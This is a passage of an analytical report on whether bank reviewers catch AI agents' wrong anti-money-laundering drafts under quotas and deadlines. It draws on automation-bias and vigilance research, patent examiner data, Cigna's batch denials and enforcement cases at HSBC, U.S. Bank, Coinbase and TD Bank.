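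Explanations of the score made the analysts even more confident, but slower and no more accurate. The researchers then tried meaningless explanations, based on details such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp. The analysts rated the quality of this information much lower, yet their performance hardly changed and they escalated no more often. So an analyst may notice that the reasons behind a machine's assessment are poor without changing how they work.

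Three people are too few to support a strong conclusion. In both experiments, the analysts also practiced without the score before using it, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed. More importantly, the analysts saw a number rather than a finished case with a recommendation, and neither paper reports how often they followed a misleading score, so neither provides a catch rate.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often fraud analysts approve an AI agent's wrong draft while working to a quota. It is less clear whether anyone has run such an experiment with money-laundering investigators. Banks seem to rely on sign-off without a direct test of it, though the experiment would be fairly simple to run.

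### Which group do bank reviewers resemble?

Bank reviewers have expert knowledge. First-level analysts know what structuring looks like, and most have a better reason to pay attention than a student earning course credit because they could lose their jobs. One might therefore expect them to do about as well as the pathologists.

Ziadeh and Knoche point out that crowd workers try to finish many tasks as fast as possible, and a throughput target gives a trained analyst the same aim. The analyst's job has also changed, because AML analysts learned to investigate alerts and now have to find the flaw in an investigation the agent has already finished. A pathologist who doubts the AI can look at the same slide again, but a reviewer who doubts what the summary says about the café's supplier has to find records that aren't in it.

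People are more likely to accept a wrong conclusion in difficult cases. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research in which people relied on AI more as the amount of information grew. Cases with many counterparties involve more information, and the models in L1 AML Bench failed most often on them, so reviewers are likely to rely on the agent most where it is least reliable.

First-level reviewers with a full queue probably resemble the physicians in the 2025 trial more than the pathologists, and some may do no better than the students in Skitka's experiment. A senior investigator with a few cases a day should do better. This difference could determine whether an agent helps at all, because reviewers in the earlier example needed a catch rate of 40% to match analysts working by hand. The students caught only about 35% of wrong instructions, so they would have fallen short.

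## What do case-per-hour targets do to a review?

People who have to decide faster tend to make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and the usual explanation is that faster decisions rest on less evidence. When a reviewer checks an agent draft, time pressure will make some mistakes harder to catch than others. A careful reviewer can spot a misplaced digit in the café's deposits in the first minute and open the cited records in the next few. The reviewer then looks up who owns the supposed supplier and asks whether the festival story fits. If a bank cuts the time for a check from 12 minutes to six, reviewers will probably still make most of the easy corrections but miss most of the hard ones.

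Reviewers also learn from a target which part of their work the bank counts, and that can change what they do even when they have time to spare.

### Counted and uncounted work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the employer can measure one part of the work but not another. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces of worse quality.

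A simple version of their model fits a bank reviewer. Let s be the attention the reviewer gives to getting through cases and v the attention given to verifying them. The bank can count cases, so it can reward s, but it can't see v. The reviewer gets:

w + b × s − C(s + v)

Here w is fixed pay, b is the reward for speed, and C is the personal burden of the effort, which depends only on the total. An extra unit of attention is equally burdensome whether it goes to speed or verifying, but only speed is rewarded. So if b is even slightly above zero, the reviewer does best by setting v to zero.

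If the bonus b is zero, the reviewer still does some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people put in a certain amount of effort without one. The reviewer then has no reason to prefer speed to verification and is willing to divide that effort as the bank asks. When the unmeasured part of the job is essential, the best contract in the model pays a flat wage, even though the employer could measure some of the output.

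Real reviewers won't stop checking altogether because of a small bonus. Many care about catching criminals, and they could lose their jobs if a missed case comes to light. The model also assumes that output is worthless without the unmeasured part. An unchecked sign-off is worthless as a safeguard, but it still has some value to the bank, because the agent's draft may be right and the file now has a signature. So a bank might accept less checking than its regulator would want.

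Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only in the first. A bank that uses an AI agent splits the work in roughly this way. The agent produces the drafts, which are easy to count, and the reviewer checks them, which is harder to measure. On this reasoning, a case target suits the reviewer's job less well than it did when analysts did everything by hand.

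### Sixty drafts in 450 minutes

A case-per-hour target harms reviews less than paying reviewers per case, because a reviewer who has met the target has no further reason to hurry. The amount of harm depends on how much time the target leaves for checking each case.

Suppose a reviewer has 450 working minutes and a target of 60 drafts. A real check takes 12 minutes, which covers reading the draft, opening the records and testing another explanation. Signing off without checking takes one minute. If the reviewer checks x drafts and signs off the rest unchecked, the day's work takes 12x + (60 − x) minutes. For this to equal 450, x must be about 35, so the reviewer has to sign off the other 25 drafts unchecked to meet the target.

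The table shows what happens at other targets. The last column assumes that reviewers randomly choose which drafts to check. It also assumes that a real check finds 80% of wrong closures, as it did for the careful reviewers in the earlier example, and that a click-through finds none.

| Daily target | Checked | Waved through | Share checked | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
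| 60 | 35 | 25 | 58% | 47% |
| 100 | 31 | 69 | 31% | 25% |
| 200 | 22 | 178 | 11% | 9% |
| 450 | 0 | 450 | 0% | 0% |

In the earlier example, reviewers needed a catch rate of 40% to do as well as analysts working by hand. At 60 drafts a day, this reviewer is just above that rate. A target of 69 would put the reviewer below it, and using the agent would then be worse than having analysts work by hand.

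Reviewers don't choose drafts at random, and one with good judgment might catch more than 47% of the wrong closures by using the 35 checks on the riskiest drafts. But the target discourages this, because the hardest cases take the longest. A case with a dozen counterparties might need 45 minutes, and the reviewer would have to leave four other drafts unchecked to make time for it.

Finding a mistake also puts a reviewer behind target. If they spend another 33 minutes rewriting a bad draft, they have to approve three more with a click to catch up. This gives a reviewer who has already found two mistakes in a morning a good reason not to look for a third.

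Some reviewers would instead give every draft the same seven and a half minutes. This is fairer to the customers and looks more diligent, but it may be worse at catching the café, because the reviewer would always stop before checking the company register. Equal time would work better if most of the agent's mistakes were easy to see.

### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study in which experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, tested some of this directly. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, each judged 20 images without help, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

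Without the AI, the timer raised the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3, as expected. With the AI, the average error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, which could be chance. The AI reduced errors overall, and it may also have lessened the effect of hurrying, but the data are too limited to establish that.

The timer did not change how often the AI led an expert to swap a right answer for a wrong one. This happened in 19 of the 280 timed assessments and 19 of the 280 untimed ones, an automation bias rate of about 7% in both.

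However, the new errors were larger with the timer. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 points without it. Each group had only 19 cases and a wide spread, so the difference may be due to chance.

There is firmer evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. The researchers measured how far each expert's final estimate had moved from the unaided one toward the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). The average was 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Reliance was lower among more experienced experts, and the drop from one experience bracket to the next, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was about as large as the increase caused by the timer. First-level bank reviewers are mostly junior, so they might rely more on the agent even without a target.

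The steady 7% is weak reassurance for a bank, because these experts had already judged every image on their own, whereas a bank reviewer sees the agent's answer first. They also had a fixed ten seconds per image, while pathologists in ordinary practice, like bank reviewers, feel pressure from the number of cases waiting. The larger errors, though, may not matter much to a bank. A reviewer either closes or escalates a case, so a badly wrong draft and a slightly wrong one can lead to the same decision.

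Earlier research on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied on automation more when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on it less. In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, people predicting students' performance with an AI's help found it harder to move away from its first answer when they had to hurry. But an experiment on consumers' price judgments found that time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

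One possible reason for the disagreement is that reading advice takes time. Hurried people may skip the advice if they already have a view of the case, but if they do not, they have little else to rely on. Bank reviewers who start from a finished draft usually have not yet formed a view of their own.

### Patent examiners

Patent offices provide better evidence about long-term effects. A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The Patent Office allots a number of hours for each application and enforces the allotments through a quota that it monitors every two weeks. Examiners get fewer hours with each promotion, presumably because experienced people work faster. For artificial intelligence applications, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one.

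Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions to study how having less time affects decisions. They compared the decisions of about 9,000 examiners before and after promotion, covering more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. As the allocated hours fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis treated experience. The average grant rate over the whole period was 68%.

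The examiners also seem to have searched less for earlier inventions. They objected less often that an invention was obvious, an objection that takes especially long to prepare because the examiner must piece together several earlier documents. The extra patents appear to have been weaker. Some inventions' owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Among these inventions, those approved by senior US examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be approved in both places than those approved by junior ones.

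Senior examiners also have less supervision, so they might have granted more patents out of carelessness rather than lack of time. Frakes and Wasserman give several reasons to doubt this. Grant rates also rose after early promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. They jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while an examiner stayed at the same grade, which makes more sense if examiners were adjusting to a tighter schedule. The fall in objections was concentrated in the type that takes the most time. Informal supervision may still have loosened, however. The foreign decisions are also only a rough guide to which US patents were invalid.

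The most useful finding for a bank is that too little time led patent examiners to approve more applications, rather than to make a random mixture of mistakes. This happened because US law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless they can state a reason for refusing it, so refusing takes a search and a written argument while granting takes almost no explanation. Where rejecting an agent's draft takes a bank reviewer more work than approving it, time pressure should likewise lead to more approvals.

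The size of the effect may be different in banks, because examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application and those in the study started without an AI's conclusion. The study still shows that trained professionals with secure jobs and a legal duty to examine each case can respond to a tighter schedule by examining less.

### Batch denials at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna offers a more extreme example. In 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. Software called PXDX compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial.

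Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 took ten seconds. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. A former executive who helped create the system said that individual reviews would mean hiring many more doctors.

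Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for one patient, a physician, calling it unnecessary, although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said the process exists to speed up payments. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically approves 94% of the claims it screens. It also said that no patient loses treatment, because the review happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. According to Cigna, its medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims, and the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. InsuranceNewsNet reported that a California judge gave Cigna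 a partial win in a later lawsuit over the system.

Cigna's best argument is that the rule is so simple that a doctor has little to add. A bank could say the same about a sanctions alert in which the customer and the listed person were born 40 years apart, but not about the café, where the decision depends on facts outside the draft.

The reporting doesn't establish that Cigna set a quota, and nobody has published the share of denials that were wrong, so the case can't show how much harm the speed caused. It does show that a company can still have a professional sign every decision when each gets only about a second of review. Cigna also had a safeguard that banks lack, because patients with unpaid bills may complain, but an internal document estimated that only 5% would appeal.

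### How agents raise the target

Suppliers encourage banks to expect very short reviews. Castellum.AI, which sells an agent for this work, says in *The End of the Manual Alert Review Era* that an alert takes five minutes to review by hand, and often 15, but 30 seconds or less with AI. Thirty seconds is half the time allowed for a click-through in the 450-minute example.

McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* says that one person can typically supervise 20 or more AI agents, and that productivity rises by 200% to 2,000%. An analyst who closes 50 alerts a day by hand, at nine minutes each, would be responsible for 1,000 alerts a day at 20 times the output, with 27 seconds for each.

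McKinsey recommends that people handle only the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15% to 20% of cases, and that banks check the quality of the rest by sampling. But 15% of 1,000 cases a day is still 150 difficult cases, which leaves three minutes for each.

Thorough checking can take up all the time that automation saves. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business illustrates this in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* with an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall says there is commercial pressure to advertise the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours.

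The same arithmetic applies to alerts. Suppose an alert takes 10 minutes by hand and, as before, checking a draft takes 12 minutes and clicking through it takes one. A bank that checked every draft would be slower than it was without the agent. To halve the time per alert, the saving reported at FNBO, it could check only about 36% of the drafts.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a real check takes 12 minutes. A good agent collects the records that an analyst used to hunt for. If this cut a real check to six minutes, the reviewer with 60 drafts could check them all and have an hour and a half left over. Suppliers mostly advertise how much faster cases get finished, but that can reflect either quicker checking or less checking. A bank would learn more by timing reviewers who had been told to find every mistake in a set of drafts.

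A bank can also have people sign fewer cases and still save time. Castellum.AI imagines a bank with 100,000 alerts a month, which take more than 8,000 hours to review by hand, and an agent that resolves 90% of them on its own. Giving the other 10,000 alerts 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, so the bank would still save about three-quarters of the work. The remaining reviewers would have time to think, but nobody would look at the 90,000 alerts the agent closed unless the bank sampled them.

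Wolters Kluwer, an information company, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. According to American Banker, 34% chose automation bias and 27% chose misaligned incentives. Elaine Duffus, a specialist at the company, connects the two, saying that if a bank rewards people for speed, "they're probably going to defer to the AI and say it looks good."

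Whether more checking is worth the money depends on who bears the harm from mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman later concluded that giving patent examiners more time would cost far less than leaving the courts to strike down bad patents, according to IPWatchdog, a trade site that disputes their premise that bad patents are a serious problem. A bank that did this calculation would see the cost of extra checking in its payroll, but much of the harm from a wrongly closed alert falls on the victims of the crime. That harm never appears in the bank's accounts unless the authorities trace the money back.

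## What do bank records show about pressure to close alerts?

When alerts arrive faster than a bank's staff can investigate them, the bank has to hire more people, let the alerts wait, get through them faster, or set its software to raise fewer. US enforcement records describe companies that put off hiring and tried one or more of the other options. Regulators publish these records when they penalize a company, often quoting internal emails and memos.

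The records are good evidence of what went wrong at a particular company but poor evidence of how often it goes wrong, because they only cover companies whose controls failed. There are no comparable records for banks that had just as many alerts and handled them well. The analysts in these cases also investigated alerts by hand, before AI agents drafted the work. Their mistakes show what happens when people rush an investigation, and rushing the sign-off on an AI agent's draft may have different effects.

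### HSBC

HSBC's US bank had to clear a backlog of over 17,000 alerts by a deadline in 2010. It cleared them, but an independent assessment found that 34% of the resolved alerts had to be redone, according to a 2012 US Senate subcommittee report. If that share held for the whole backlog, about 5,800 alerts needed a second review. Some of the customers behind those alerts were probably innocent, but the first review wasn't good enough to determine which ones.

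According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2012), the bank's department that investigated alerts was "severely under-staffed", thousands of alerts had piled up, and staff "often cleared alerts without adequate review". The bank later reviewed thousands of backlogged or cleared alerts and filed hundreds of SARs on transactions that were more than a year old and totaled billions of dollars. FinCEN does not separate the alerts that analysts had wrongly closed from those that nobody had opened, so it is impossible to tell how many suspicious cases the analysts missed.

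The bank also closed some alerts in bulk. With limited exceptions, it did not review wire transfers through its foreign banking customers' accounts if they came from countries it rated as lower risk. In 2008, it lowered one country's rating from "cautionary" to "medium" and then cleared more than 4,000 unresolved alerts. A bank that lets an agent close alerts on its own could also close them in bulk by changing a setting.

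Former employees described the pressure to close alerts in Reuters' *HSBC's money-laundering crackdown riddled with lapses*, a 2012 investigation of the bank's compliance office in New Castle, Delaware. Everett Stern, who worked there as a compliance officer from October 2010, said that "the name of the game was to close as many as you possibly can". In the same building, contractors were re-examining old transactions because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had ordered a review after finding multiple failures in the bank's controls. One contractor called the operation a factory, and another said supervisors "wanted quantity, not quality". A contractor also said that investigators who couldn't find information about the other party to a transaction had to close the case, even if it seemed suspect.

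Most of these contractors were former law-enforcement officials. If their accounts are right, their experience did not prevent inadequate reviews, because supervisors told them to close cases they knew needed more work.

HSBC told Reuters that the quality of the work in Delaware met its high expectations, and that senior managers and quality-assurance teams regularly reviewed it. The contractors were anonymous, and Stern had fallen out with the bank and later settled his claim that it had retaliated against him. But their description of hurried closures fits what FinCEN found, and the 34% figure suggests that the bank's own checks missed at least some poor work.

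The best evidence of pressure on individual analysts is an email that Stern took with him. American Banker's *HSBC Whistle-Blower Presses for New Laundering Probe* describes the email, in which a manager praised the Delaware staff for clearing a large number of alerts and listed the employees who had closed the most in the past week. The list resembles the monthly scorecards that Cigna's doctors received. It gave analysts a reason to close more alerts but no credit for escalating a case correctly. Stern also claimed that the bank had moved hundreds of former debt collectors with no compliance experience into anti-money-laundering jobs. If so, many of the analysts trying to get onto the list were still learning to recognize suspicious transactions.

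### U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the country, kept its workload down by limiting the number of alerts. Its main monitoring tool, Security Blanket, scored account activity each month by how unusual it was for the customer. The bank set the tool to raise a fixed number of alerts for the highest scores, as the software's supplier had recommended, instead of flagging everybody above a certain level of risk. It cut this number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing. It also capped alerts from the six of its 22 separate detection rules that usually produced the most.

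If the café with the ten cash deposits had the 501st-highest score in a month, Security Blanket would raise no alert, and no analyst would have to make a decision about it. If it had the 499th-highest score, an analyst would investigate. Whether the café was investigated would therefore depend on how many other customers scored higher that month.

A separate policy, the 90-day rule, stopped the detection rules from raising a new alert on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert on the café in January, these rules would not raise another until April, however much cash went through the account.

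The *Complaint* (2018) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the bank kept the caps largely to avoid hiring. Even in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets, it employed 32 money-laundering investigators. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the number at 30 and quotes an employee's note that the alerts the bank worked were "based solely on staffing levels". FFIEC tells examiners to look for this practice, and the OCC had warned the bank about it several times.

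The bank knew from its own tests that its caps on alerts left suspicious activity uninvestigated. From 2007, investigators regularly reviewed a sample of activity that had fallen just below the cut-off for the detection rules, as if it had raised an alert. In November 2011, staff concluded that between 30% and 80% of the transactions they had reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a SAR. FinCEN gives the average as 50%. Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off so that the bank would investigate more alerts. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

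Both agencies say it did so because the results were a liability. In a 2009 memo, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program had written that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to work more alerts, and had described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation that employees had prepared for the chief executive.

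After the caps came to light, a consultant sampled the hidden activity, and the bank later carried out a look-back under an OCC order. The complaint gives these results:

| Review | What reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own tests, 2010–2011 | Activity just below the cut-off for the detection rules | 30–80% led to a SAR |
| Consultant's sample, detection rules | 68 accounts | 38% had no reasonable explanation, or potentially none |
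| Consultant's sample, Security Blanket | 97 accounts | 22% had no reasonable explanation, or potentially none |
| Look-back | 24,179 alerts | 2,121 SARs, about one for every 11 alerts |

The bank probably found the most in its own tests because it looked just below the cutoff, where the riskiest of the hidden cases were. The look-back went further down the list and also covered high-risk customers and Western Union transfers, which the bank had not been monitoring properly. The look-back led to 2,121 reports on transactions worth $719 million, although it covered only part of the period when the caps were in force.

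Most of the hidden alerts would not have led to a SAR. The consultant estimated that if the bank had kept Security Blanket's monthly limit at 1,000 alerts instead of lowering it to 500, it would have filed another 561 SARs between April 2006 and December 2008. To do so, it would have had to investigate about 16,500 more alerts, or 29 for each SAR. Every bank has to limit the alerts it investigates, because investigating everything would waste most of its effort. U.S. Bank's mistake was to base the limit on how many investigators it had, and then to stop the tests that showed the limit was too low.

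Doing the work would not have been very expensive. The look-back's alerts and reports would have taken about 6,000 to 21,000 hours, or three to eleven people working for a year, assuming five to ten minutes for a first-level review and two to eight hours for a full investigation. This is a low estimate, because some alerts need a full investigation but don't lead to a SAR. FinCEN's penalty, which also covered other failures, was $185 million.

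Raising the caps without hiring would have left the same 30 or so people with less time for each alert. A cap protects the quality of the reviews that analysts do carry out, but it also makes those reviews a poor guide to the whole system. A check of U.S. Bank's closed alerts might have found careful work on every one and revealed nothing about the customers whose activity the cap kept from review.

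U.S. Bank also has one of the few well-documented rubber-stamped sign-offs in this field, though it concerns the monitoring software rather than an alert. The OCC wanted an independent validation of the system. The manager who ran the system wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to review it, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything. The colleague read the document and signed a statement that it made sense and he believed it was accurate. The manager told him that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and that the colleague was "sufficient" until regulators forced the bank to hire them.

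The colleague did read what he signed, and he may have been right that it made sense. But he relied on the account of the person whose work he was supposed to check, and his signature met the requirement with almost no effort. A reviewer who reads an agent's draft, finds it plausible and approves it without opening the records is doing much the same thing.

### Coinbase

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones much as banks do. Its business grew far faster than its compliance department. In November 2021, customers made 25 times as many transactions as in January 2020, and by the end of that year Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. It told its regulator that it could clear them by the end of February 2022.

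Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" the backlog, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order*. In April 2022, slightly behind schedule, Coinbase reported that the backlog was gone.

But Coinbase's own quality-assurance reviews had already found serious problems in March. In May, it hired an audit firm to check a sample of the work of three contractors, apparently companies, which had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts were not up to standard. The auditors rejected 96% of the 186 alerts they examined of one kind that one contractor had cleared, so Coinbase decided to recheck all of that contractor's roughly 11,000 alerts. For another contractor, the failure rate for one kind of alert was 73%, and Coinbase sent about 41,000 more alerts back for review.

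These figures describe the worst of the work, because Coinbase chose to check three contractors it already knew had quality problems. The 96% and 73% also each apply to only one kind of alert. The order doesn't explain what counted as a failure. An alert might fail because the contractor closed a suspicious case, or because the notes were too thin to support a correct decision. Many of the AI models' drafts in L1 AML Bench had the second problem, with the right disposition but an inadequate record. The regulator found possible money laundering and drug trafficking in the backlog, as well as suspected activity related to child sexual abuse material, but it attributes these examples to the delay rather than to the contractors' mistakes.

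The deadline was tight for the company, but individual contractors may have had enough time. A backlog of 100,000 alerts shared among 1,000 people comes to 100 each, or two or three per working day over January and February. Even at 15 minutes per alert, that is less than an hour's work a day. The real workload could have been much heavier, because new alerts kept arriving, some contractors may have started late, and the order gives no figures for hours or targets. But it would have to be many times heavier to leave too little time for an ordinary first-level review.

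Poor preparation seems a better explanation. In January and February, Coinbase's training could not cope with so many people, and it did not properly track who attended. The contractors' firms did not always meet Coinbase's quality control standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing their checks. The deadline probably did its damage earlier, by making the company take on a thousand people before it could train or supervise them. Slowing such reviewers down might not have helped much, since people who don't know what to look for can miss it just as easily with more time.

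The case also shows that a backlog can appear properly cleared for months when it is not. Coinbase told the regulator in April that the work was finished, a month after its own reviewers had found serious problems, and did not disclose those problems until July. Without the audit of a sample, the 73,000 alerts would have stayed in the records as resolved. Coinbase eventually agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and to spend another $50 million on its compliance program. In the order, the regulator credited the company with cooperating and investing heavily in fixing the problems.

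### TD Bank

A more recent case shows how a budget can put pressure on reviews even when nobody sets a target for them. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay $3.09 billion. According to the Justice Department, as quoted on the blog NYU Compliance and Enforcement, senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm" for almost ten years. This meant that the bank's budget was not to rise from year to year, even as profits grew.

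According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD's global head of anti-money-laundering and the officer in charge of the US program at times listed developing the program within a flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. TD has admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admits nor denies FinCEN's other findings.

From 2016 to 2019, TD's investigations unit had long backlogs of alerts, and the bank's directors received reports that marked its teams as "red". In 2016, the head of the unit said it was short of more than a dozen full-time employees, but recommended extending temporary workers' contracts and waiting to hire. TD began hiring more people in 2020, but by 2022 the number of staff had fallen below the 2020 level while alerts kept rising. Once regulators were investigating, the bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering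 staff in the six months to May 2024.

Not all of TD's failures involved alerts. FinCEN describes an investment fraud in which more than $300 million passed through the bank in over 3,000 transactions between 2018 and 2023. Nearly half of the transactions involved checks, which TD did not monitor properly, so for many of them investigators would have had nothing to review, however much time they had.

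Kyle Daddio, a former FBI employee now at the advisory firm Stout, describes a cycle in American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles*. He says banks often respond to an enforcement order by hiring contractors, clear what they have to clear, and then "start letting people go". His colleague Scott Rosenbaum adds that some banks have enough people, but that the staff don't know what to do with an alert because they don't understand why the software raised it. Both consultants sell help with these problems, but Coinbase's experience supports what they say about contractors and training.

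### Quotas, deadlines and budgets

In all four cases, the pressure that regulators documented came mainly from deadlines and budgets. The HSBC email comes closest to an individual throughput target, but it only praised the people who closed the most alerts. Analysts may feel little difference between a quota and a manager who publishes a ranking, but the difference affects how a bank can fix the problem. Removing an hourly target would not have helped at U.S. Bank, where about 30 investigators worked as many alerts as the bank thought they could manage. At Coinbase, more time would not have fixed the poor training of a thousand contractors.

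Bankers in the Wolters Kluwer survey disagreed about the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias and misaligned incentives were the two most common answers, but 21% chose a skills gap and 17% chose "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that the bank has not approved. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that she had expected incentives or skills to come first.

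The survey measures worry rather than behavior. Someone who picked automation bias may never have seen a colleague approve a wrong draft, and the question covered all of a bank's uses of AI, not only alert review. It also listed the risks as alternatives, although they may have the same cause at a bank. If managers reward speed and skip training, reviewers have a reason to accept the agent's conclusion and are less able to question it.

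AI agents could relieve the pressure that led to these failures. U.S. Bank capped its alerts because investigating them required staff, but an agent could investigate every alert at little extra cost. An agent could also draft reviews for a backlog like Coinbase's without the company having to hire a thousand people. At companies that would otherwise leave such alerts unopened, even a mediocre agent might find crimes that would have been missed.

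A bank that requires a human signature would still need people to check an agent's drafts. Suppose the agent drafts decisions for a backlog of 100,000 alerts and a team of 32 reviews them, the number of investigators U.S. Bank had in 2012. The team would need about 83 working days to check each draft properly at 12 minutes apiece, or seven days to click through them at one minute apiece. The managers choosing which review to pay for would be the same ones who put off hiring investigators.

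Banks may also be tempted to shrink the team. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that everybody has a human in the loop now, but that companies will always have a commercial incentive to remove those people because running agents and people together costs more. TD cut staff while alerts were rising and the work was visibly late. If an agent wrote the drafts, they would arrive on time, so a bank couldn't tell from a backlog that too few people were checking them.

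## Do reviewers miss more when true cases are rare?

Nearly all alerts are innocent, which is a problem even for a well-staffed team with no quota. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look at each case. This prevalence effect is easily confused with the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watching. The two need different remedies, because a rest may restore a tired watcher but leaves true cases just as rare.

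### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They missed more of them as the watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the test he reported in 1948, people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and pressed a button whenever it jumped two steps at once. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in shifts that usually lasted two hours.

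The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for designers of military vehicles, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

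Mackworth's watchers could miss a signal by looking away for a second, but a case file stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when the signal remains in view. Detection doesn't always decline in complicated work either. The National Academies describe experiments in which people monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. Another experiment, with three displays, found a steeper decline than usual. Mackworth's clock experiment is weak evidence that bank reviewers do worse in the third hour than in the first, though they may well do so.

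### Tools, tumors and baggage

The prevalence effect is more relevant to banks because it occurs when people set their own pace. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

These people may have stopped searching too soon, or they may have seen the tool just after pressing the button for "absent". To find out which, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 adults (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 2007). Half could press a key to correct their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants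 got regular prompts to take a break and a warning not to answer "absent" automatically, but these did not prevent the misses in the group without the key.

If reviewers missed rare cases only because they pressed the wrong key, a bank could solve the problem with an undo button. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity mattered much in radiology, where a doctor typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image rather than under three. They cited a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy.

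In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that they were in a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

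The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew that no real patient depended on them, which should have made them less careful, but they also knew they were being tested, which could have made them more careful. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study, also led by Wolfe, in which newly trained screeners examined five sets of X-rays. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

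### Ability and threshold

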